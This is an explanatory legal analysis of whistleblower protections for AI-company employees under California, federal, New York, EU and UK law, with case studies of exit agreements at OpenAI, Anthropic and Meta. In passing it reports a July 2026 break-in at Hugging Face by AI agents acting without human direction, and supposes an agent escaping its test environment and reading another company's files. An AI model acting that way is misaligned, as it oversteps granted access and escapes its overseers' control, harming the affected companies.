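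The billion-dollar threshold would have been a serious obstacle for an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The attack meets the definition's requirement on cause because no person directed the agents. But the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that such an attack might injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A warning that an agent might escape its test environment and read another company's files would probably not have been enough on its own.

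### Where the report can go, and what the employee gets

SB 53 protects reports to the California attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Covered employees can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send their own incident reports there. An employee can still report a suspected violation of law to that office under section 1102.5.

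The SB 53 section contains no trade-secret exclusion like the one in section 1102.5, so a covered employee who has to include technical details to explain a danger to the attorney general seems better protected under SB 53. The California Legislature's *SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models* also exempts her report from public-records requests, so a competitor or journalist cannot obtain it that way.

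Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send the reporter monthly updates and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director whom a report accuses. All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either with a workplace notice or in writing each year.

Employees may use the anonymous channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI identifies this gap. For example, a tester might sincerely report a danger based on one badly run experiment. She would have used the channel properly, but if the company identified and dismissed her, she would have no claim under SB 53. The law does not expressly forbid the company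 from trying to identify her, which may be easy if it has only 15 covered employees.

Under either section, a court may make the employer pay a winning employee's reasonable legal fees. SB 53 also lets a covered employee ask for a temporary court order before trial. She has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct is discouraging her colleagues from using their rights. The order does not stop the company from disciplining her for something unrelated, according to the text published by FindLaw.

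Section 1102.5 adds a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, paid to the employee. The Institute for Law & AI calls this meagre for companies with revenue over $500 million, and contrasts it with the $1 million maximum for other breaches of SB 53. The damages an employee can win in court are a more serious deterrent.

### Whom the two statutes leave out

The table shows which section would protect a person who reports to a listed recipient with reasonable cause.

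| Person | Suspected violation of law | Catastrophic danger with no suspected violation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tester at a frontier developer | Section 1102.5; also SB 53 if its transparency rules are involved | SB 53 |
| Engineer at the same company with no safety duties | Section 1102.5 | Neither |
| Safety tester at an AI company below the computing threshold | Section 1102.5 | Neither |
| Agency worker placed at a frontier developer | Probably section 1102.5 | Unclear |
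| Self-employed contractor | Neither, unless a court treats the person as an employee | Neither, unless a court treats the person as an employee |
| Employee of an outside evaluation group | Section 1102.5, against the group itself | Neither |

AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses, so some of the people left out are likely to be the first to find a danger. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee. Agency workers have a better argument, because section 1102.5 expressly applies to some companies that use another firm's workers. An outside evaluation group has no such protection if an AI company ends its contract over an unwelcome report.

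SB 53 also leaves out many harms. A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help does not count as a catastrophic risk under the law, however much damage it does. The dangers to teenagers that Beiermeister says she warned OpenAI about don't count either. Neither statute protects an employee who publishes a warning, even if people are in imminent danger.

### Kim's warnings to xAI

xAI dismissed Kim in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so his statutory claims depend on section 1102.5. He should have little trouble with the recipients. Ba supervised him, Musk ran the company, and the head of legal could presumably investigate. Hendrycks was an adviser and may not count, but Kim raised the same concerns with people who do.

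The content of the weapons warnings is a bigger problem. Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, say that Grok would be distributing weapons information to users whom xAI "knew or had reason to know" intended violence, but the federal statute they cite requires actual knowledge. Kim has to show that an engineer in his position could reasonably have thought xAI broke this law, though not that it did. xAI can also argue that he was predicting future violations rather than disclosing one. A log of Grok giving bomb-making instructions to a user who had announced an attack would largely answer both objections, but the complaint does not describe one.

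His warnings about racial bias have a better chance of being protected, though perhaps not under the law that seems most relevant, the Government Code section that Kim cites. That section says that AI systems "should" not discriminate. It reads as a statement of aims, and it is hard to see how a private company could violate it. This matters less for his public-policy claim, which requires a fundamental policy rather than a violation, but xAI can argue that such a general aim is not fundamental enough.

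Kim may have a stronger argument under consumer law. His lawyers also cite a California statute against misrepresenting a product's qualities, and say he believed xAI was telling consumers that Grok was safe and unbiased. His August 2025 report found that Grok systematically discriminated against certain racial groups. If xAI was advertising the opposite, the report contained evidence of a false claim, as Chatterjee says his experiments did. xAI will probably ask whether Kim was thinking about advertising at the time or his lawyers thought of it later.

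The complaint also alleges that xAI acted because it believed Kim would disclose violations to his superiors or to the government. This allegation could help him if a court finds his earlier warnings too vague, because Ba dismissed him the week he was due to present his findings to the company's leaders. But the presentation would still have had to reveal something Kim reasonably believed was illegal.

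### The same warnings in 2026

An xAI employee with Kim's career who gave the same warnings in 2026 would probably not be a covered employee while he ran research tools. He almost certainly would be once he moved to the safety team and began collecting data on catastrophic risks.

His warning about biological weapons would then need to describe a specific danger, but it would no longer need to involve a violation of law. A complaint that the safety team has too few staff doesn't describe a specific danger. Test results showing that Grok can find and correct the errors in a user's procedure for producing anthrax would come much closer, unless textbooks or websites already offered the same help. He could take those results to his manager or the attorney general, and SB 53 would forbid xAI from punishing him for it.

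SB 53 would not, however, cover the warning about bombs, even if the bomb could kill hundreds of people. A conventional explosive is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a person who follows a chatbot's instructions is still the one carrying out the attack. Racial bias is also outside the definition. For either warning, the employee would, like Kim, need to identify a violation of law.

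If xAI is a large developer and its own safety framework promises tests for biological risks that it then skips, any employee can report the breach under section 1102.5. Kim also alleges that Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests required by EU rules, but section 1102.5 covers only federal, state and local law. An employee who reported such conduct in 2026 would do better to point to any false statement about catastrophic risk that the company made in the process.

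### Results shared with an outside evaluator

Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI complained about their contact with outside safety organisations, and in Korbak's case the organisation was METR. Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects a disclosure to METR, even one that reveals a crime, because METR is not a government agency or a public body and has no authority over OpenAI's employees.

Korbak's answer that talking to METR was his job does not change this, because a report made as part of the job must still go to a listed recipient. His answer may be good evidence that he had permission to share the information, which would undermine OpenAI's stated reason, but it does not by itself give him a whistleblower claim.

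A public-policy claim would need a law that encourages employees to be candid with evaluators. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use outside assessors, but it gives employees no right to speak to them. An employee would have a stronger case if the framework promised an evaluator complete test results and a manager ordered her to leave some out. Obeying might put the company in breach of its framework, and therefore of SB 53. If she were fired for refusing, she could rely on the protection for employees who refuse to take part in a violation.

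An employee's report to a listed recipient would stay protected even if she later disclosed information to someone not on the list. Suppose Dana discovers that her company has given an evaluator incomplete results. On Monday she tells her manager that this breaks the company's framework, and on Tuesday she sends the evaluator the missing results. The company dismisses her on Friday for mishandling confidential information. The law protects Monday's report but probably not Tuesday's disclosure, so her case would depend on whether the report contributed to her dismissal.

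## Federal, New York, EU and UK law, and the deadlines for each claim

An employee California's statutes don't cover may have a claim under another law. For example, an engineer in New York with no safety duties has legal protection if she warns her manager of a specific danger that breaks no law, while a colleague in San Francisco who gives the same warning probably doesn't. Some of these laws also allow larger awards than California's. But one deadline is only seven days, and an employee who waits can lose her best claim before she has spoken to a lawyer.

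### Fraud on investors: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of companies with publicly traded securities who report what they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. It covers reports to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or anyone at the company with authority to investigate.

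A safety warning qualifies as a report of fraud only if it also suggests that the company misled somebody. In *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology* (2014), a manager at an engineering firm complained that a colleague was marking fire-safety designs as reviewed without properly reviewing them. The firm dismissed the manager, who argued that he had reported a fraud on shareholders. A federal appeals court in New York rejected his claim because he had not shown why lapses of that kind would matter to the shareholders of such a large company.

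Suppose Dana's company has listed shares, and its annual report tells investors that it tests every new model for help with biological weapons before release. Dana knows that it skipped this test for the latest model it released. If she emails her manager only that the test didn't happen, she has reported a danger and perhaps a breach of SB 53. If she adds that this contradicts the annual report, she has also reported what may be a false statement to investors. She would need some reason to think that investors would care. That is easy to argue if the model is the company's main product, but hard if it is a small research model. If the annual report had made only a vague promise, such as "we take safety seriously", pointing to it would probably not be enough, since courts rarely treat such statements as fraud.

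False statements to customers may count too. The Act lists wire fraud separately from securities fraud. In 2011 the Labor Department's review board decided that a report of wire fraud need not concern shareholders, though some courts have disagreed.

The employee must complain to OSHA within 180 days of learning of the decision to dismiss her. If the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. This option is valuable because OSHA has upheld only about 1% of these complaints in recent years. A successful employee can get her job back, lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, which appeals courts have read to include emotional distress. The Act does not provide double back pay or punitive damages.

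### What the listings of SpaceX and Anthropic change

SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Anthropic both listed their shares in 2026. When they did, their employees gained the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection against retaliation, which staff at Google, Microsoft and Meta already had. xAI has no listed shares of its own, but its staff are covered if its results appear in SpaceX's consolidated accounts. OpenAI does not appear to have listed, so the Act generally does not protect its employees.

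A listed company also has to publish far more about itself, including the main risks to its business, which gives safety staff more statements to compare with what they know. A company can mislead investors by warning that something "could" happen when it already has. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on this theory over a privacy flaw in the social network Google+. A developer would run into the same problem if it described a model's escape from its test environment as a hypothetical risk after one had already escaped.

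The listings came too late for Kim, because neither xAI nor SpaceX had listed shares when xAI dismissed him in September 2025, and the 180-day deadline passed in March 2026. It is less clear whether the Act would protect an Anthropic employee who gave a warning before the listing and lost her job after it, because the Act would have applied to the company when it dismissed her but not when she gave the warning.

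### Dodd-Frank: tell the SEC first

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 doubles back pay and lets an employee go straight to federal court, but only if she reported a possible securities violation to the SEC in writing before the company retaliated. She has six years from the retaliation to sue, or three years from when she learned the key facts if that is later, with an outer limit of ten years.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, because he had reported suspected violations only to senior management, and not to the SEC, before the company dismissed him. The Court added that an employee who reports to both the SEC and her employer is protected even if the employer punishes her only for the internal report and does not know about the report to the SEC.

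The order in which an employee reports can therefore greatly affect how much she recovers. An engineer on $400,000 a year who is out of work for nine months loses $300,000 in pay, which Dodd-Frank would double to $600,000. If she tells her manager on Monday, loses her job on Tuesday and writes to the SEC on Wednesday, she gets nothing under that Act, though Sarbanes-Oxley may still protect her report to her manager.

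Dodd-Frank also covers private companies, because they too can defraud investors. Gruendel says he objected that Figure AI had gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors. He could not use Sarbanes-Oxley because Figure has no listed shares, but he could have had a Dodd-Frank claim if he had reported to the SEC in writing before he was dismissed.

### Employees who act together

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It clearly covers robot technicians who write a joint letter because they fear injury. A joint letter about dangers to the public has a much weaker claim to protection. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that employees may campaign on wider issues that affect them as employees, but said that the connection to their interests as employees can become too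 weak for the Act to protect them.

A 1953 ruling is even less encouraging. The Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. An AI company would argue that a post calling its model reckless is like those leaflets. Researchers could strengthen their position by also writing about how the company treats them, for example by asking for clear rules on what they may tell outside evaluators without risking their jobs.

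The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline or direct others. Gebru and Mitchell, who led a team at Google, were probably supervisors, and so was Kim if he had that authority over the staff of his research tools group. Wang's title of programme manager would not be enough to show whether Wang was a supervisor, since a person can run a project without authority over the people working on it.

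An employee has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. She can't sue on her own, because the agency's lawyers decide whether to pursue the case. The board can order reinstatement and back pay but not punitive damages.

### Government contractors and dangers to workers

Since 2013 federal law has barred government contractors from retaliating against employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A parallel statute covers defence contractors. These laws may be useful to AI staff, because in July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

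The statutes require several other kinds of wrongdoing to relate to a federal contract or grant, but their wording does not attach that condition to dangers. An employee could argue that any serious danger at one of these companies qualifies. The company would answer that Congress wanted to police public contracts rather than everything a contractor does. Protection also depends on who receives the report. Congress and an agency's inspector general both count, but a report inside the company has to reach someone responsible for investigating or dealing with misconduct, and an ordinary line manager may not have that responsibility.

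The employee has three years to complain to the inspector general of the agency concerned, and can go to federal court if the agency rejects her complaint or takes too long. Newsroom America reported that a Senate bill to expand whistleblower protections for contractors was on the House's list of business for 30 November 2026.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act bans retaliation against employees who raise dangers to workers, but they have only 30 days to complain to OSHA, and only the Labor Department can sue. Gruendel sued about two months after his dismissal, which would have been too late for such a federal complaint, though California's workplace-safety law allows more time.

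### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The leading proposal for a federal law on AI whistleblowers is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It would protect whistleblowers who report security vulnerabilities, such as a weakness that could let a foreign power steal a model. It would also cover reports that a company has broken federal law in its AI work or failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security.

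This bill would cover Aschenbrenner's memo far better than any current law does. He warned that OpenAI's defences against espionage were too weak, which is a security vulnerability even if no statute required stronger ones. Sayidali and colleagues also point out that the bill's standard is considerably broader than SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold.

Under the bill, an employee would complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. According to a summary by Congress Docket, the bill uses Dodd-Frank's limits of six, three and ten years for lawsuits and offers reinstatement, double back pay and compensatory damages. The summary lists no punitive damages. The bill would also void agreements that force such disputes into arbitration.

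Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* notes that the bill would protect independent contractors as well as employees, but would not protect deliberately false reports. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could exclude evaluators contracted to test frontier models and employees who report breaches of state AI law. The second gap would affect Dana, who reported that the company had skipped a test required by SB 53, a state law. Because skipping the test did not violate federal law, she would have to show that it also left a substantial danger unaddressed.

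The bill went to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* recorded no further action as of June 2026. That month Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version appears to have become law by early December. If neither does before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the proposal in the next one.

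### The safety bills of 2026

Members of Congress have written several broader AI bills this year, not all of which protect whistleblowers. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* with whistleblower protections (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). They left those protections out of the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July.

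*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online analysis of that bill, calls the omission odd. The bill would let any member of the public report an AI incident to the government in confidence, but would not protect an employee who was fired for doing so. The July version would also have overridden SB 53. If a court had read the override to include SB 53's whistleblower section, safety staff in California would have lost their protection for reporting dangers that break no law, with nothing to replace it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer displaces stronger state laws.

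Campaigners for AI regulation did not treat whistleblower protections as essential either. In a September letter to the Senate's leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other groups said the protections deserved attention but left them out of their minimum demands for a federal law (ARI, 2026).

Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined another safety bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November and released draft text in early December. The announcement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties but does not mention whistleblowers. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a further safety bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

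A law like the SAFE AI Act would help employees in California even without whistleblower terms, because it would require models to meet government safety standards. A tester who reported that a model fell short would then be reporting a suspected violation of federal law, which section 1102.5 already protects. Hashim and colleagues say most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so this protection might not apply until then.

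Another autumn bill is specifically about whistleblowers, though not about AI. On 9 October, three House members proposed to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). The commission polices deception of consumers in most industries, so an employee who told it that a chatbot's advertised safeguards did not work might qualify, as Jones might have when he wrote to it about Microsoft's image tool.

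None of these proposals appears to have become law. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September many Democrats were already talking about AI legislation as a task for 2027.

### New York

New York's courts refused to create a public-policy exception to at-will employment, but the state's legislature has gone further than California's in one respect. Since January 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected workers in any industry who report an activity they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers former employees and individual contractors as well as current staff.

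Dana's Monday email about pathogens would be much more likely to be protected in New York than under California's general statute. Attaching the test results would help, because a company could argue that the email alone is too general to describe a specific danger. In New York, unlike California, a reasonable belief is also enough to protect an employee who refuses to take part.

An employee can report to a supervisor or to a public body. Before going to a public body, she must make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, unless an exception applies, such as an imminent and serious danger or a reasonable fear that the company will destroy evidence. She has two years to sue. A court can reinstate her, award lost pay, impose a penalty of up to $10,000, and award punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully, maliciously or wantonly.

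New York's frontier AI statute, the RAISE Act, does not appear to contain whistleblower provisions as enacted. But from January 2027 it requires large developers to follow published safety plans and report serious incidents, and staff in New York will be able to report breaches of those duties under section 740.

Illinois has a similar general law. Since January 2025 it has protected good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers to employees or the public. Illinois legislators also passed a frontier AI bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state where the employee works usually matters more than where the company has its headquarters.

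### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Breaches of the AI Act are covered from 2 August 2026. Under that Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. Skipping an evaluation can therefore breach EU law, even though it would be legal under most US law. The Directive also protects people who report conduct that complies with the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose.

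The EU Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group of people than any of the US laws, including contractors, job applicants, former staff and people who work for subcontractors. An evaluator whom an AI developer hires through another firm would generally qualify.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. Employees can use it anonymously and receive replies through a secure inbox. They do not have to try an internal channel first. They can also go public if the authorities have not taken appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

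The biggest difference from US law is the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted for duly justified reasons. Suppose a researcher in Dublin reported a skipped evaluation to the AI Office, and the developer she worked for dismissed her a month later for mishandling information. The developer would need to produce evidence of what she had mishandled and why it justified dismissal, not just a short press statement about a breach of trust.

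National law sets the deadlines and the remedies. In Ireland, where many US technology companies have their European headquarters, an employee normally has six months to bring a claim and can win up to five years' pay. She has only 21 days to ask a court for temporary relief. In Germany an employee normally has three weeks to challenge a dismissal.

An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report about a model sold in Europe. But if her employer fired her, she would ordinarily have to rely on US law, so she should also identify any American rule the company has broken.

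### The United Kingdom

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and several US developers have offices there. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects a worker who reasonably believes that a report is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. One is that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The danger need not involve a breach of law, and it can be in another country.

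The word "likely" could be a problem for warnings about catastrophes. In *Kraus v Penna*, an employment appeal tribunal decided that "likely" meant more probable than not in a neighbouring clause about breaches of legal duties. A researcher who thinks a model has a 2% chance of causing thousands of deaths might not meet that test. She could answer that people are already in danger when a company exposes them to such a risk, but tribunals have not settled how this applies to AI.

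UK law gives the broadest protection to reports made to the employer. It protects reports to official regulators under slightly stricter conditions, though the government's list of regulators does not appear to include one for AI safety. It also protects some disclosures to the press, for which California has no comparable protection. These disclosures qualify if the worker acts reasonably and meets further conditions, such as having already told her employer, or if the problem is exceptionally serious.

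Compensation for a whistleblower's dismissal has no upper limit in the UK, which matters to researchers with large salaries and unvested equity. An employee can also ask for interim relief, but only within seven days of the end of her job. If she convinces the tribunal that she has a "pretty good chance" of winning, it can order the company to take her back or keep paying her until the full hearing. She keeps the money even if she later loses. To win, she must show that her report was the only or main reason for her dismissal, which is a stricter test than California's.

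The traditional deadline for the full claim is three months less a day. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for six months, but an employee should meet the shorter deadline unless she has confirmed that the longer one applies to her dismissal.

### How the deadlines apply

California's deadlines are fairly long. An employee generally has three years to sue under section 1102.5 and two years to bring a public-policy dismissal claim, but she should sue within one year if she also wants the section's civil penalty. Kim sued less than nine months after his dismissal, so he met all three deadlines.

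If California law governs Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024, his time for a public-policy claim ran out in April 2026, but he has until April 2027 to sue under section 1102.5. Beiermeister has until January 2028 to bring a public-policy claim and until January 2029 to sue under section 1102.5. For Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the same two deadlines fall around October 2028 and October 2029, but a charge under the National Labor Relations Act would be due around 1 April 2027. Gebru and Mitchell ran out of time for both Californian claims by early 2024. Those who can still sue would not necessarily win.

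The table lists the main claims. Of the Californian claims, the one under SB 53 is open to the narrowest group of people, partly because of late amendments described in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

| Law | Who can use it | Where to file | Deadline | Double back pay? | Punitive damages? | Reinstatement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code sections 1102.5 and 98.6 | Employees who report suspected violations of law | State court, or the Labor Commissioner | 3 years in court (1 year for the penalty); 1 year with the Commissioner | No | Possible | Possible |
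| California SB 53 | Safety staff of frontier developers | State court | Probably 3 years | No | Unsettled | Possible |
| California public-policy (Tameny) claim | Dismissed employees | State court | 2 years | No | Yes | Rare |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies and their subsidiaries who report fraud | OSHA; federal court if there is no final decision in 180 days | 180 days | No | No | Yes |
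| Dodd-Frank Act | People who first reported a securities violation to the SEC | Federal court | 6 years, or 3 from learning the facts; at most 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| National Labor Relations Act | Non-supervisory employees who act together | National Labor Relations Board | 6 months | No | No | Yes |
| Federal contractor laws | Employees of government contractors | Agency's inspector general, then federal court | 3 years | No | No | Yes |
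| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Employees who report dangers to workers | OSHA | 30 days | No | Possible | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | AI employees and independent contractors | Labor Department; federal court if there is no final decision in 180 days | 6 years, or 3 from learning the facts; at most 10 | Yes | None listed | Yes |
| New York Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | State court | 2 years | No | Yes, for wilful, malicious or wanton conduct | Yes |
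| EU Whistleblower Directive | Anyone with a work connection who reports a breach of listed EU law | National court or tribunal | Set by each country; for example, 3 weeks in Germany and 6 months in Ireland | No | Depends on the country | Depends on the country |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Employees, for dismissal; other workers, for lesser harm | Employment tribunal | 7 days for interim relief; 3 months for the full claim, or 6 once the new limit applies | No; compensation has no cap | Not for dismissal | Possible, but the employer can refuse and pay more |

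## Agreements, arbitration and countersuits

An employee who meets every deadline can still lose her claim, or have to argue it in private, because of a document she signed. Staff at AI companies typically sign several when they join and another when they leave.

| Document | When employees sign it | What it can do to a claim | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | On joining | Gives the company a reason to dismiss or sue an employee who shares information | Cannot stop reports of suspected violations to the authorities |
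| Arbitration agreement | Usually on joining | Moves the claim from court to a private arbitrator | Federal law exempts Sarbanes-Oxley claims and sexual-harassment cases |
| Equity plan | With each grant of shares or options | Decides what the employee keeps on leaving, and whether she can sell it | Varies with the plan's terms |
| Separation agreement | On leaving | Usually ends existing claims in return for severance pay, and may forbid criticism | Cannot stop reports to the authorities; California also protects speech about unlawful acts |

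### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign a release of their legal claims and a non-disparagement clause with no end date. The clause also barred them from revealing that it existed. Anyone who did not sign within 60 days could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. Piper made the terms public in Vox on 17 May 2024, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*.

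Daniel Kokotajlo had left the month before without signing. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times later valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million. By refusing, he stayed free to criticise OpenAI, though he still had to protect its confidential information.

Leaked documents showed how hard it was to refuse to sign. OpenAI gave at least two people seven days to decide. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, the company repeated the deadline. Another employee hired a lawyer and declined the first version. OpenAI then told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, which are occasional chances for staff of a private company to sell their equity for cash. That would have left him with equity he had no obvious way to sell.

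Altman apologised on 18 May. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. But Gizmodo reported that he and Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, had signed some of the documents. Altman had signed the 2023 papers of the company that held staff equity. Those papers let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, so it could have fired a critic and taken equity she had already earned.

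In a 2025 court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor. Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to read every clause, though he may not have done so.

OpenAI reversed the policy on 23 May. According to NBC Los Angeles, it wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo could keep his. It also released them from their non-disparagement clauses, except where the clause was mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online essay, pointed out soon afterwards that few of the hundreds of people affected had publicly confirmed their release. Some of the rest may still have had mutual clauses, while others may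 have seen no reason to post about it.

Five US senators then questioned OpenAI about its treatment of staff. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Kwon replied at the end of July and pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements. The senators had also asked whether the company would give up other ways to penalise critics, such as keeping them out of tender offers. The company answered only that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

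### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC about a complaint they had filed over the agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up SEC whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit terms.

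The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency's staff. A company can break the rule through an agreement's wording, even if it never enforces the agreement. In the first such case, in 2015, the SEC fined the contractor KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, although it knew of no one the statement had silenced. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, Monolith Resources, $225,000 for making departing employees give up whistleblower rewards, which is close to what the OpenAI complainants alleged.

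The SEC still enforces the rule. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). But it does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI. The SEC often closes investigations without telling the public, so the lack of an announcement doesn't clear the company. It generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could still act over agreements from early 2024.

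In August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had granted those requests (Grassley 2024). Such requests would be good evidence that staff believed they needed permission. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer.

Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. It would not have let a former OpenAI employee criticise the company in a newspaper, which is what the non-disparagement clause mainly prevented.

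### Practice at Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in July 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say that they had.

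McCandlish also said some of the old agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that his had clearly forbidden him to mention it. Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, confirmed that he had signed a concealed clause in return for cash when he left Anthropic in 2022. The company released him from it when he asked.

Meta has gone furthest in enforcing such a clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy, signed one in 2017 when Meta dismissed her. She says Meta fired her because she was about to give its personnel department evidence of sexual harassment by an executive. Meta says the reasons were poor performance and toxic behaviour. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out in March 2025. Meta began an arbitration on 7 March and obtained an interim order against her by 12 March, according to Selendy Gay's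 *Notice of Motions and Motions* (2026), a court filing by her lawyers. The arbitrator found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without the order, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing.

She sued in federal court in June 2026 to overturn the order and the agreement, which she says she signed under duress. She alleges that Meta wants $50,000 for each breach and has sent people to photograph her at public events (Ortutay, 2026, *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*). Meta calls the book "divorced from reality" and says she is using the courts to sell it. At an August hearing, Meta argued that she had agreed to arbitration when she accepted $780,000 (Law360, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). At $50,000 each, 16 breaches would cost her more than that payment. The judge does not appear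 to have ruled yet.

Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI appears to have published its exit agreements. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain had contracts that barred them from joining a competitor for up to a year while receiving full pay. California does not enforce such bans.

### What an agreement cannot take away

California gives departing employees more freedom to speak than Rule 21F-17 does. Since 2022, section 12964.5 of its Government Code has barred separation agreements from silencing employees about "unlawful acts in the workplace". These include any conduct an employee reasonably believes is unlawful, and she may disclose it to anyone. A non-disparagement clause must state this exception, and the employer must give her at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have met that requirement, so the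 legal minimum does little to help an employee with a large sum at stake.

Suppose Dana signs a non-disparagement clause and then posts that her company skipped a legally required test. She has a good argument that section 12964.5 protects the post, although the company could reply that a danger to the public is not an act "in the workplace". The section does not help her if she posts only that a lawful model is reckless, and it still lets employers protect their trade secrets.

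The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 2023 that employers may not even offer non-supervisory staff a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The board's position on this has changed with its political majority, so an employee needs to check that the ruling still stands before relying on it.

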